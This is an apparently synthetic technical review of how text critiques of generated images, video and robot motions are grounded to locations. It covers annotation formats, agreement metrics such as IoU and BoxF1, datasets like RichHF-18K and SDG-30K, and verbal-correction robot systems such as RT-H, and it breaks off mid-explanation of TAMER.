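# Text critiques of images, audio, video and robot actions, and how they are tied to the right part

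## Why a comment on a picture, a sound or a movement needs a location

A critique is a description in words of what is wrong with an output, sometimes with a suggested fix. People, and now AI systems, write critiques of AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Developers use them to repair a single output or to train the system that made it. A correction is a critique given to a robot to change what it is doing or will do next time. In each case, the receiver has to know which part of the output the words refer to. That part is the critique's location, and linking the words to it is called grounding.

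A generated image of three people at a table may show six hands, so the comment "the hand is wrong" may not be enough to identify the faulty one. If one hand plainly has six fingers, the reader will find it at a glance. If two are malformed, or the fault is slight, the reader has to guess, and an image editor given the comment as an instruction may redraw a good hand, or all six. The comment also doesn't specify the kind of fault. Extra fingers are an artifact, a fault visible in the output itself. A well-drawn hand holding a fork when the prompt asked for a spoon is a prompt mismatch (many papers call it misalignment), which a reader can find only by reading the prompt.

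Critics of text and code can identify the part they mean more easily because they can quote it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to comment on code, which attaches each comment to a quoted section of the answer. Under the annotation standard from W3C, the body that sets technical standards for the web, an annotation on text can select its passage by copying it, along with a few characters from either side in case the same words occur elsewhere. An annotation on an image needs a rectangle or a drawn shape instead, and one on a video needs a range of seconds. If the copied words and their surroundings still match several passages, software that follows the standard should treat the comment as applying to all of them. A longer quotation usually removes this ambiguity, but there is no equally easy fix for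 a comment on a picture that refers to "the hand".

### Forms a location can take

| Form | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Point | One position | A click on the sixth finger |
| Bounding box | A rectangle, as four numbers | A rectangle around the hand |
| Mask | Every pixel that belongs to the fault | The exact shape of the hand |
| Heatmap | A value at each point of a grid, for how strongly that point is judged faulty | High values on the fingers, fading towards the wrist |
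| Time interval | A start and an end | Seconds 30 to 60 of a recording |
| Box followed through time | One box for each video frame | A rectangle that stays on a waving hand |
| Dimension of movement with a time window | A direction or a rotation, and when it went wrong | Too far left during the first stretch of a reach |

A point takes one click but doesn't show how far a fault extends, so it cannot distinguish a bad fingertip from a bad hand. A mask shows the exact extent but takes the most work to draw. *Where, What, Why, and Importance* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses boxes for a dataset of about 30,000 generated images, as a compromise between precision, the annotators' time and what current models can write. Zhang, Yu and colleagues object to heatmaps partly because, when a heatmap is made from points that people clicked, the size of each hot area depends on a chosen radius and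 is a poor guide to the true size of the fault. A heatmap also cannot attach a separate reason to each of two faults. A box around a hand does not show whether the problem is the fingers, the ring or the fork, so the annotators also had to describe each fault by citing visible evidence, such as "left hand has six fingers", and the rules banned "looks wrong".

Some faults, such as a missing object, have no obvious location. *Rich human feedback for text-to-image generation* (He and Li, 2024) shows a heatmap for the prompt "A snake on a mushroom" that marks the top of the mushroom, where the missing snake should have been.

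The location of a robot's error often can't be seen in a camera image. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) added a small constant offset to every movement command of a simulated arm. An AI model monitoring the arm compared the commanded motion with the actual motion and reported that the hand had ended up about 1.6 cm too far left, with about 6 degrees of unwanted rotation. The hand looked normal in the camera image, so a box around it would have added little. The useful location was an axis of movement and the period over which the error built up, and the correction ("push right, slightly") named the axis.

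### Measuring whether two locations agree

Two people who mark the same fault rarely draw the same box. Researchers therefore measure the agreement between boxes using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

Suppose two annotators each draw a box 100 units wide and 100 high, and the second box sits 50 units to the right of the first. The boxes share 50 × 100 = 5,000 square units and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000, so their IoU is one third. This fails the usual threshold of 0.5, although a person looking at them might well say that they mark the same place. The boxes pass only if the sideways shift is at most a third of their width, which leaves little room for error when the fault is small. In one output that Zhang, Yu and colleagues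 print, the box around a malformed hand is 41 units wide on a scale where the image is 1,000 units wide, so a sideways shift of 14 units, less than 1.5% of the image's width, is enough to fail.

BoxF1@0.5 extends the measure to a whole set of boxes. The evaluator pairs predicted boxes with reference boxes one to one and counts a pair as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, recall is the share of reference boxes that the critic found, and BoxF1 balances the two:

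BoxF1 = 2 × correct pairs ÷ (predicted boxes + reference boxes)

If the reference has three faults and the critic marks two places, one of them correctly, the score is 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.4.

A critic that looks in the right place can still get a low score. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues had sixteen new annotators mark the test images again, the new boxes for artifacts scored 0.278 against the originals. The score rose to 0.462 at an IoU threshold of 0.1, which requires little overlap between boxes. So part of the disagreement was about where to draw the edges of the boxes, and much of the rest was about which faults to mark or how to divide them.

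### The models that produce outputs and critiques

A diffusion model generates an image, video or sound by removing noise in many steps. In training, developers mix noise into real examples and teach a neural network to undo the damage; to generate, the model starts from pure noise and cleans it up a little at a time, following the prompt. Many recent generators use a close variant, flow matching, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, describe as a straight blend between an image and noise:

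x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

Here x₀ is the clean image, x₁ is the noise, and t runs from 1 (all noise) down to 0 as generation proceeds. The network predicts the direction to move at each step. Below, "diffusion model" refers to both kinds.

Every step of this process alters the whole image at once, so the model doesn't finish the hand before moving on, the way a language model finishes one sentence before starting the next. The steps go from coarse to fine because natural images carry most of their energy in large shapes, which rise above the noise first. Early steps therefore fix the layout, and late steps settle edges and textures (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026, *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*). If a critique points out an arm in the wrong position, the error probably arose in an early step, while blurred fingernails probably arose in a late one.

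A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and writes text, which can include coordinates, so it could serve as a critic that locates flaws. Given a picture of a ballerina on a skateboard, the VLM that Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained wrote a separate box and description for each of two malformed hands, so nobody had to work out which hand each description referred to. The researchers also prefer boxes to heatmaps because a heatmap is not text, and a VLM often needs an extra component to produce one.

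A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy, a program that controls how a robot moves. It turns camera images and an instruction into a short sequence of movement commands, called a "chunk". The robot carries out some of these commands, and the model then computes the next chunk from new images. Developers train such policies on instructions that name tasks, such as "pick up the orange juice", so a policy may be unable to use a correction like "push right, slightly". Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested a related policy, built on a video generator, while a random offset disturbed its movements. When they appended such corrections to the prompt, the policy's success rate fell from 0.42 to 0.16. A correction that names the correct axis can still do harm if the system receiving it has never learned to connect such words to its own motion.

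### Which part earned the score

To train a generator on judgments of its outputs, developers have to turn those judgments into numbers. The simplest choice is a scalar reward, one number for the whole output. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it in plain terms, a sample's value depends entirely on how it compares with its peers from the same prompt. The quantity that drives the update is the advantage:

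advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model draws the three people at the table four times, and the images score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Suppose also that the last image scored lower only because one hand has six fingers. The faces, table and lighting are as good as in the other images, but the update pushes the model away from them just as hard as from the hand.

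Deciding which part of an output earned the score is called credit assignment. *SpatialFlow-GRPO* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an editing instruction that asks for four changes: turn a skirt bright red, put a small dog by a child's feet, replace a cross on the wall with the letter V, and remove a person from a doorway. If a model makes three of the four changes, a single score cannot show which one failed. The same problem arises across the steps of generating an image. Savani and colleagues point out that an early step may give an object the wrong colour and a later step may correct it. The finished image scores well, so training reinforces the mistake along with the correction.

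Training still works with a single score for each image. With enough samples, images with bad hands score lower on average, because differences in the tables and the lighting average out. Liu and colleagues used only whole-image rewards and raised the accuracy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions. The argument for using locations in training is therefore that they speed it up and help correct faults too small or too local to change the total score much.

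A spatial reward gives each location in an image its own score, which raises difficulties that marked text does not have. *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* (2026), a paper on training image generators to draw legible writing, describes two. The same position can hold different things in different samples, such as a hand in one and a lamp in another, so comparing samples position by position may compare unlike things. In the early, noisy steps of generation, the link between a region and what will end up there is also unreliable.

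### Earlier work with pointing and marked text

Pairing words with a marked place is much older than generative models. Bolt (1980), in *Put-That-There*, described a room at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology where a user sat before a wall-sized screen, wore a position sensor on the wrist, and moved coloured shapes by talking and pointing. In "Put that there", "that" meant whatever the user was pointing at, so the user did not need to know its name. The system read the pointing position when it heard "there", so the user could pause before saying it. The user could also use words alone, as in "Move the blue triangle to the right of the green square", and could leave out "blue" if there was only one triangle on the screen. But such a description needs a landmark, and an empty stretch of screen has none. Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen, in *Put-that-there*, reported that the system could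 ask the user aloud about ambiguous input.

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), usually known as Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), is the clearest precedent in training for text. Annotators marked the irrelevant or false spans of an answer, and the language model received a reward at the end of each sentence or part of a sentence, whereas earlier methods gave one reward at the end of the whole text. Missing information has no span to mark, so it was scored for the whole answer. Annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one, so the researchers set the size of the rewarded segments accordingly.

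In their question-answering test, people preferred the new method's answers in 30.5% of cases and those from ordinary preference training in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. That margin is modest, and it can't be credited to location alone, because the new method also separated the types of error. A second experiment, on toxic language, isolates location better because it used one type of error and the same automatic toxicity scorer, and varied only the timing of the reward. Scoring each sentence reduced the toxicity measure to 0.081, compared with 0.130 when each text got one score, and the writing stayed more fluent. Software can find the boundaries between sentences, but the boundaries within a picture have to come from another source.

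Current work offers three views of where these locations should come from. The first is that the critic should mark the place, as Bolt's users did by pointing, because the critic already knows what the comment refers to. The second is that the receiving system should work out the location from the critic's description and the output, which saves the critic extra work. The third is that a trained critic model should judge the output and identify where and why it is faulty.

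The disagreement between them comes down to three questions that experiments can address. The first is whether a critique that states a location leads to better training or better repairs than the same critique without one. The second is what a system does when the words fit several places, as "the hand" does in a picture of three people at a table. It may ask which hand is meant, guess, or change all of them. The third is whether the system changes only what the critique names, since it may find the right hand and still redraw the face beside it.

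## The case for having the critic mark the place

Someone who complains that "the hand is wrong" in a picture of six hands knows which hand they mean, but the comment doesn't identify it unless they also click on the hand. The first reason to have the critic mark the place is that it takes them almost no effort, while a receiver that has to infer the place from the words may get it wrong.

Marks help most where the place has no handy name. A smear on a stretch of wall, or a sleeve that melts into the tablecloth, is easier to point at than to describe. Marks also keep several faults separate, because each mark can have its own comment.

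Critics may also be more consistent when they have to show the fault. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, had the same six annotators use two methods to judge images made from 30 prompts. They rated each image from 1 to 5 for realism and freedom from artifacts, and they brushed over the regions that looked faulty. Each image's brushing score was the share of its pixels they had marked. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.39 for the ratings and 0.82 for the brushed areas. The highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart on 62% of the images, while brushing produced no gap of that relative size.

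This evidence is weaker than it looks. The brush score measures only how much of the image people marked, not where, so two annotators who brush equal areas on different hands get a perfect agreement score. A gap of the same relative size would also require two people's marked areas to differ by 40% of the whole image, which is almost impossible when most faults are small.

Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026), in *ArtifactLens*, argue that boxes take more effort to collect than yes-or-no labels for the whole image, and that most applications don't need them. A whole-image label is enough to filter a dataset, discard bad samples or train a reward model. This is reasonable for those uses, but someone who wants a hand in the image repaired has to indicate which one.

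### Clicking on faults: RichHF-18K

*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes RichHF-18K, the best-known dataset of marked faults, which covers about 18,000 generated images. The images come from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection generated mostly with variants of Stable Diffusion, and most of those selected are meant to look like photographs.

An annotator read the prompt, examined the image and clicked on each fault, using one kind of point for artifacts and another for prompt mismatches. Each click represented a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height. The annotator then marked the words in the prompt that the image did not show. If the prompt specified a yellow cat and the image showed a black one, the annotator had to click on both the word "yellow" and the cat. Finally, the annotator scored the image from 1 to 5 on plausibility,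 match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. The annotator did all of this on one screen, so that the scores would be based on the faults already marked.

Liang and colleagues chose points over boxes because they found them "much faster to mark", and because a few discs can cover a region of any shape. The 27 annotators worked about 3,000 hours in total. Three people annotated each image, so each annotation took a little over three minutes on average, including the scores, the marked words and any searches for unfamiliar names in the prompt.

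Because the marks have a fixed radius, they are a poor guide to a flaw's size. On a square image 1,000 units wide, each disc is 100 units across and covers about 0.8% of the area. Zhang and colleagues' critic model drew a 41-by-52-unit box around a ballerina's malformed hand. A single click would cover nearly four times that area. The same model drew a 434-by-792-unit box around the whole dancer, who should have been upside down. An annotator would need at least 44 clicks to cover that box.

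### What averaging loses

Liang and colleagues combined the three annotations of each image by averaging the scores and taking a majority vote on each prompt word. They turned each person's clicks into a map of discs and averaged the three maps into one heatmap. Each point on the heatmap has a value of 0, one third, two thirds or 1, depending on how many people marked it. Averaging reduces the weight of stray clicks, and obvious faults get the highest values because everybody marks them.

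Suppose, though, that a generated arm is bent in two impossible places. One annotator clicks on the shoulder, one on the elbow and one on the wrist. All three have noticed the same bad arm, but the discs around their clicks don't overlap, so the heatmap shows three faint spots. Three unrelated faults, each noticed by one person, would look the same. Two separate faults on neighbouring fingers can also merge into one hot area, because the discs are wider than the fingers.

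A value of one third is ambiguous in another way. It may come from a careless click, or from the only annotator careful enough to count the fingers on a hand in the background. Because the value records how many people marked a spot, it reflects how noticeable a fault is more than how bad it is. Liang and colleagues report that their annotators marked more faces and hands than necessary, partly because people naturally look at them, and that they had to keep asking annotators to be less fussy. A slight flaw on a face can therefore get a higher value than a severe one in a corner.

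The combined record also loses the link between words and places. If an image has both the wrong colour and the wrong action, the record contains two marked words and a heatmap with two warm areas, but it doesn't show which word goes with which area, even though each annotator knew this when clicking.

*Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026) describes a way to combine several people's outlines without averaging them. Three annotators examined each image in turn, each seeing the earlier outlines and adding any faults that had been missed. Three annotators then independently rated every outlined fault as clear (1), ambiguous (0.5) or absent (0). A fault that only one person spotted keeps its full shape, and the ratings record any doubt about it separately. Because later annotators saw the earlier outlines, the method cannot show whether they would have marked the same places on their own.

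### Drawing boxes: SDG-30K

Zhang and colleagues built SDG-30K to record each fault separately. It contains 30,096 images, about 7,500 from each of four recent generators (FLUX.2-dev, Z-Image-Turbo, LongCat-Image and SANA-1.5), all made from Pick-a-Pic prompts. The 112 annotators drew a box around each fault, labelled it as an artifact or a mismatch and described it in at most 30 Chinese characters. They then checked the whole image again for missed faults and adjusted the box edges. They saw no machine-made suggestions, and two rounds of review settled disagreements.

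The annotation took about 1,085 hours, or roughly two minutes per image, so boxes with descriptions were practical to collect. The total can't be compared directly with that for RichHF-18K, whose annotators also gave four scores. About a quarter of the images had no faults, about 36% had only artifacts, 16% had only mismatches and 23% had both.

Zhang and colleagues then used Gemini 3 Pro, a vision-language model from Google, to expand each short description into 18 to 45 words of English, write a step-by-step account of how one might find the faults, and score each fault's importance from 1 to 100. They gave Gemini the human annotators' boxes and labels as hidden context, and told it to keep them unchanged and write as though it had found the faults itself. The step-by-step accounts are useful for training a critic model, but they don't record how any person found a fault. Some of the detail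 in the longer descriptions must also come from Gemini, since the originals were so short.

Two annotators checked Gemini's importance scores by rating 250 faults each on the same five-tier scale. They chose Gemini's tier 65% of the time and came within one tier 97% of the time. The 97% figure means little because most scores fall between 30 and 80, so a rater who always answered "moderate", the middle tier, would also nearly always be within one tier. The rank correlation of 0.79 is better evidence that Gemini and the human raters put faults in a similar order.

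### Points, heatmaps and boxes as records of a fault

Part of the appeal of boxes is the text that comes with them, but points can have text too. *MagicMirror* (2025) criticises RichHF-18K because its "artifact region" marks don't distinguish one type of artifact from another, a problem that adding words to the marks would address. *Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation* (2026) introduces GenBlemish-27K, which keeps the disc of one twentieth of the image's height but gives each of its 27,507 faults a category and a description averaging about 12 words. Its images have 4.6 marked faults on average, and almost half of all the faults are in hands, so without a mark the reader would often have to work out which hand a description refers to.

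| Record | Keeps nearby faults apart | Shows the size of a fault | Words for each fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged heatmap (RichHF-18K) | Not if the discs overlap | No, discs have a fixed size | None, only marked prompt words for the whole image |
| Point with description (GenBlemish-27K) | Yes | No, discs have a fixed size | Category and short description |
| Box with description (SDG-30K) | Yes | Yes, as a rectangle | Type and short description |

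An editor has to know how large a fault is to decide how much to repaint, but a person reading the comment may need only a point marking where it is.

*SalArt-VQA* (2026), a test of whether models understand artifacts, has annotators record where a fault is both in words and as a box, along with the type of fault and the visible evidence for it. The words can show which object a slightly misplaced box was meant to enclose, and the box can settle which object is meant when the words fit two.

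### Critiques of app screens: UICrit

Interface design has a similar dataset, *UICrit* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It contains 3,059 critiques of 983 mobile app screens, collected from seven designers, and each critique has a box around the region it concerns. The designers had to state what good design would look like, how the screen fell short and how to fix it. The critiques in the image datasets describe the fault but not how to fix it.

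The designers wrote about three quarters of the critiques themselves. The rest came from, or overlapped with, comments by an earlier Gemini model. The designers accepted only 776 of its 5,927 comments as valid. Models of that generation were poor at locating things, so the designers saw only the text of these comments and drew the boxes for the valid ones themselves. They could do this because a designer who accepts a comment about a button can see which button it fits.

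Unlike a picture, an app screen comes with a list of its buttons, labels and images and their positions. Duan and colleagues used this list to count the elements inside each box. Critiques of single elements and of groups were about equally common, and smaller shares concerned the whole screen or no element at all. "The buttons are too small" could refer to two buttons or to all of them, and the box shows which ones the designer meant.

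Designers still disagreed about whether critiques were valid when the place was marked. Six other design experts judged critiques of six screens, shown with their boxes. Their agreement was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the human-written critiques averaged 0.75 on a scale where 1 meant valid. We also can't tell from the original dataset whether designers would box the same problems, because only one designer worked on each screen. *Visual Prompting with Iterative Refinement for Design Critique Generation* (2024) uses a later version with three designers per screen and 11,344 critiques of 1,000 screens.

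### Whether people mark the same places

These datasets assume that careful people would agree on where a fault is. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking sixteen people who had not worked on SDG-30K to annotate its 1,151 test images independently. They then scored the new annotations against the originals.

| Agreement with the original annotators | Artifacts | Prompt mismatches |
|---|---|---|
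| Whether the image has any such fault (F1) | 0.792 | 0.712 |
| Share of images without such a fault that new annotators also left unmarked | 0.774 | 0.818 |
| BoxF1@0.1 | 0.462 | 0.563 |
| BoxF1@0.5 | 0.278 | 0.409 |

The top two rows concern only whether a fault exists, and annotators often disagree even on that. The F1 for artifacts is 0.792, but a person who answered "yes" every time would score about 0.74, because about 59% of the dataset's images contain an artifact. The second row shows the disagreement more clearly, since the new annotators marked at least one artifact in 23% of the images where the original annotators had found none. If the test images have the same mix of faults as the whole dataset, these figures imply that the two groups gave the same yes-or-no answer on artifacts for about 77% of images, and likewise on mismatches.

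This disagreement arises before anyone draws a box, so critics who used only words would disagree in the same way. Burgess and colleagues asked ten people whether each of 600 images contained a deformed hand, without asking them to mark anything. Agreement between pairs of people averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance. The majority vote missed 38% of the images that the source datasets had labelled as having a bad hand. Likely causes included small or blurred hands, stylised pictures, crowded scenes and partly hidden fingers.

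The two box scores in the table can be used to estimate how much of the remaining disagreement is about edges. Both use the same pairing of boxes and the same denominator, so dividing the stricter score by the looser one gives the share of loosely matching pairs that also pass the stricter test. That share is 60% for artifacts and 73% for mismatches, so people who mark the same fault draw noticeably different boxes in 40% of cases for artifacts and 27% for mismatches. But edges account for only about a quarter of the gap between the BoxF1@0.5 scores and a perfect 1. The rest comes from boxes that have no partner even at an IoU of 0.1.

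Some of those unpartnered boxes come from annotators counting problems differently. Under SDG-30K's rules, annotators had to draw separate boxes around independent problems but could merge small ones that belonged to a single failure. Suppose two malformed hands are side by side, each 40 units wide and 50 high, with a gap of 20 between them. One person draws a box around each hand, and the other draws one box around both. The large box has an IoU of 0.4 with each small one, so BoxF1@0.1 is 0.67 and BoxF1@0.5 is 0, although the two people agree completely about what is wrong. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), a study of how to measure agreement between annotators, treats merged and split boxes as a separate type of disagreement from shifted boxes and missed objects. Nobody has published such a breakdown for SDG-30K, so the share due to counting is unknown.

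Mismatches may also score higher partly because their boxes are larger. An average mismatch box covers 9.9 times the area of an average artifact box, which makes it about three times as wide, so the same slip of the mouse reduces the overlap much less.

People agree well on boxes in other annotation tasks, so the boxes themselves are not the main difficulty. In *TargetFinder* (2026), three people redrew boxes around the buttons and other widgets on desktop screens, and for most of the images they matched the first annotator with an average F1 between 0.85 and 0.99 at an IoU of 0.5. Blurry edges don't explain the lower agreement on artifacts either. Rip currents have no sharp boundary in the water, yet *RipBench* (2026) reports that two experts reached an IoU of 0.5 on 98% of paired boxes. The comparable figure for artifacts in SDG-30K is 60%.

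Annotators agree less when they have to decide what to mark. In *ViDoRe V3* (2026), people boxed the parts of a document page that supported an answer, and their boxes overlapped with an average IoU of only 0.497. The page had clear edges, but annotators could reasonably differ on whether the evidence was a sentence, a paragraph or a whole table. People marking a fault in an image can differ in the same way. One may box the extra finger, another the hand and a third the whole arm.

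How much this disagreement matters depends on how the mark is used. When a critic asks for a repair, the mark only has to show what that critic meant, even if someone else would have complained about a different hand. The disagreement matters more when developers pool many people's marks to train a model, or grade a model's boxes against one person's. One variant of the critic trained by Zhang and colleagues scored 0.288 on artifacts, slightly above the human 0.278, although they call the human scores an upper bound for such a model. A model trained on the original annotators' boxes can learn habits that sixteen newcomers don't share, so the human score measures how consistent people are with each other, and a model can exceed it.

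### Faults without an obvious place

An object that is missing from an image has no pixels to mark, so Liang and colleagues told the RichHF-18K annotators to mark the prompt instead. If the prompt asked for a snake and the image had none, annotators were to click only on the word "snake". The same instruction covered wrong numbers and wrong positions. In the example of the snake and the mushroom, however, the annotators had also marked the image. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that absent objects are somewhat ambiguous to label, and they suspect that noise in the mismatch heatmaps is one reason their model predicts those heatmaps less well than artifact heatmaps.

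SDG-30K has no marked prompt words, so every fault needs a box. The rules require a tight box around the defective location and give "hat mentioned in prompt is absent" as an acceptable description, but they don't specify where the box for an absent hat should go. A missing hat would naturally go above somebody's head, but a missing dog could stand anywhere on a lawn, so two annotators who both notice that it is missing may draw boxes that don't overlap. Wrong counts cause a similar problem. If a prompt asks for two cats on a sofa and the image shows three, one annotator may box a single extra cat and another all three. If the cats are of equal size and side by side, the IoU is one third at best, which is below the usual threshold.

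In UICrit, some critiques have boxes that contain no interface element. These include comments about missing elements, where the box is drawn where the element should be. Comments on button usability fall into this group most often, usually because the designer wants a new button. A box on an empty part of the screen is useful here because it also shows where the designer would put the button.

Eldesokey and colleagues concede that their brush doesn't properly capture missing objects or parts of objects. They avoided this problem for text inside images by showing annotators a row of tiles, one for each word requested in the prompt, with gaps between them. Annotators marked each word as correct or incorrect, so they could reject the tile for a missing word, and they marked a gap if extra text had appeared there. Agreement on single tiles and gaps reached an alpha of 0.96, compared with 0.63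 when the same annotators answered yes or no for the text as a whole. The method requires a list, known in advance, of everything that should be present. A prompt can provide that list for the objects it names, and the marked words in RichHF-18K in effect use it this way, but it can't provide one for the fingers on a hand. Even when a word such as "snake" is marked, an editor still has to choose where the snake should go.

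Faults of style, mood or composition have the opposite problem, since they cover the whole image. RichHF-18K scores aesthetics but doesn't mark where the faults are. It does count excessive blur as an artifact, but covering a completely blurred square image with discs would take an annotator well over a hundred clicks. SDG-30K includes style among the prompt mismatches, so a photograph gets a box as a fault if the prompt asked for a watercolour. Zhang and colleagues leave aesthetics and composition out of the dataset, however, so if the prompt names no style, annotators can't record that a picture is dull or badly composed. Eldesokey and colleagues favour marking for artifacts but went back to a 1-to-5 rating for aesthetic quality.

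UICrit keeps comments that apply to the whole screen and lets the designer draw a box around all of it. These comments are most common among critiques of colour contrast, probably because a poor background colour affects everything in front of it. The box doesn't narrow down the place, but it shows that the designer meant the whole screen and didn't just forget to mark a part.

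## The case for relying on words alone

To mark a fault, a person needs a free hand and an output that stays still. Someone watching a robot arm reach for the wrong jar may have neither, but they can still say "a bit to the left". People correct each other this way all the time, without training or equipment. The case for relying on words is that AI systems should learn to use the corrections people already give.

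Words can also express reasons and degrees. In *Hi Robot*, a paper on robots that follow open-ended requests, someone tells a robot, "you have to get lower, otherwise you'll keep missing". The reason also indicates how low the robot should go, which is low enough to stop missing. A box around the gripper would not convey the direction or the reason.

But a critic who draws a box can add the same words, so this shows only that the words are useful. The argument for omitting the box is that the words often already give the location. "Left" gives a direction of movement, "the blue marker" identifies an object, and the timing of a spoken comment shows roughly when the problem occurred.

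Marking is also hard when the output is a movement. Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024) found in *RT-H* that people who labelled robot recordings often misplaced the points where one motion ended and the next began, and misjudged the robot's direction because of the camera angle.

### Words that change the movement under way

Some early systems combined words with another kind of input. *No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023) describes LILAC, which lets someone steer a robot arm with a joystick while talking to it. The joystick has only two axes, but the robot's hand can move in three directions and rotate in three ways, so LILAC uses the person's words to decide which movements the joystick controls.

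Suppose the person says "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf". A small neural network takes this sentence, the position of the arm and the positions of nearby objects, and computes a matrix B with six rows and two columns. The robot then moves according to

movement = B × joystick position

where the joystick position is two numbers and the movement is six. At first, pushing the stick down brings the hand towards the book. If the book reaches the shelf at the wrong angle, the person says "tilt down a little bit", the network computes a new matrix, and pushing the stick left now tilts the book. Once the book is straight, the person presses a button to cancel the correction.

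Some corrections, such as "towards the blue marker", depend on the scene, while others, such as "tilt down", mean the same thing everywhere. Cui and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 sort corrections into these two kinds, and the network ignores the positions of the arm and objects for the second kind. It can therefore learn "tilt down" from a single demonstration, without seeing the phrase used in many different positions.

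Twelve people tried LILAC on tasks at a desk, along with an earlier version that accepted no corrections and a robot that worked alone. LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage, and its lead was statistically significant for grasping, carrying and finishing the task. This is limited evidence for relying on words alone, though, because participants still controlled the distance and timing by hand. Some made so many corrections that they ended up moving the arm along one axis at a time. LILAC also processes each remark separately, so it can't interpret "no, the other way".

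*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the joystick with spoken corrections. Every four seconds, the robot's high-level policy uses recent camera images to choose a phrase such as "pick up the sponge". A low-level policy turns the phrase and the current images into movements of two arms. A person who sees a mistake says "stop" and then, for example, "move to the left". This phrase replaces the high-level policy's choice, and the low-level policy carries it out like any other. The system saves each correction with the camera images, and the researchers later retrained the high-level policy on these records so that it would issue such corrections itself. They left the low-level policy unchanged.

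Speech was convenient for collecting the original training data because the operators were controlling both robot arms by hand. They described each movement into a microphone and pressed one of two foot pedals to show whether a phrase was a new instruction or a correction. They needed the pedals because the words alone didn't reliably show which phrases were corrections. Software could then delete the stretch just before each correction, because that stretch probably contained a mistake.

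Shi and colleagues ran 20 trials of each version on each task. When packing a small bag without help, the robot managed one item in 65% of trials, two items in 20% and three items in none. Live corrections raised these rates by 25 to 50 percentage points. After retraining, the robot working alone improved on its original rates by 20 to 45 points. The gains were smaller in two other tasks, at 15 to 20 points for preparing trail mix and 15 to 25 for cleaning a plate. Before retraining, the high-level policy rarely issued corrections. Afterwards it did so without prompting, for example by sending the low-level policy an instruction to open the gripper wider before another attempt.

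Even with a person correcting it live, the robot was far from perfect. A phrase can only help if the low-level policy knows how to carry it out, and Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from improving that policy. They also suggest that people might benefit from being able to point, which their system can't handle.

Belkhale and colleagues gave the robot a vocabulary of small motions. Their software reads the robot's movement records, matches each dimension of movement to a word, drops the dimensions that barely changed and lists the rest by how much they changed. For example, when the arm mostly moves forward while the gripper starts to close, the software labels that stretch "move arm forward and close gripper". This produced more than 2,500 phrases without human labelling.

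The robot policy RT-H works in two steps. It predicts a phrase from the camera image and the task, then predicts the movement from all three. To correct it, a person types a different phrase or presses a shortcut key, and the second step carries out the new phrase. Because the second step still uses the image and the task, the same phrase can produce different movements. "Move arm left" places a packet precisely above a bowl in one task and fits a lid onto a jar in another. The robot policy in *RoboThink* did worse when it received similar phrases, but it had never learned them, whereas RT-H was trained on 100,000 demonstrations labelled with the phrases it uses.

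Belkhale and colleagues then tested whether RT-H could learn from corrections. They collected 30 corrected attempts at each of eight tasks and used them to train only the phrase-predicting step. For comparison, they had people correct RT-2, an older policy that doesn't use phrases, by taking over the arm with virtual-reality controls. Training on the same number of these corrections reduced RT-2's average success from 25% to 13%. RT-H improved and finished about 50 percentage points ahead.

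RT-H had started about 15 points ahead, so the corrections don't explain the whole gap. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the movements people made when they took over differed too much from those in RT-2's original training. When someone corrects RT-H with a phrase, the policy itself produces the movement, so the new data resembles the old. This is an advantage of words over demonstrations, but it doesn't show that words are better than marks, which the experiment didn't include. The phrases are also quite precise about location, because each one names a dimension of movement and applies from the moment the person enters it.

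Learning from corrections made RT-H worse at one task. It often grasped an oatmeal packet and then kept predicting "close gripper", probably because that phrase was too common in the corrections.

### The delay between an error and the remark about it

A correction that changes what the robot does next doesn't need to identify when the error began. Teaching the robot to avoid the error next time does require that information, and people speak late. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites an average delay of one to two seconds between the start of a mistake and someone stopping the robot. The demonstrations in *Yell At Your Robot* contain 50 recorded steps per second, so a two-second delay would cover 100 steps.

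TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, deals with this delay for a simpler kind of feedback. A person watches a program act, for instance in a game, and presses a key to approve or disapprove. TAMER starts from an estimate of how likely each length of delay is, and spreads the credit or blame over the preceding steps:

share for a step = probability that the delay is longer than the time since the step ended and shorter than the time since it began

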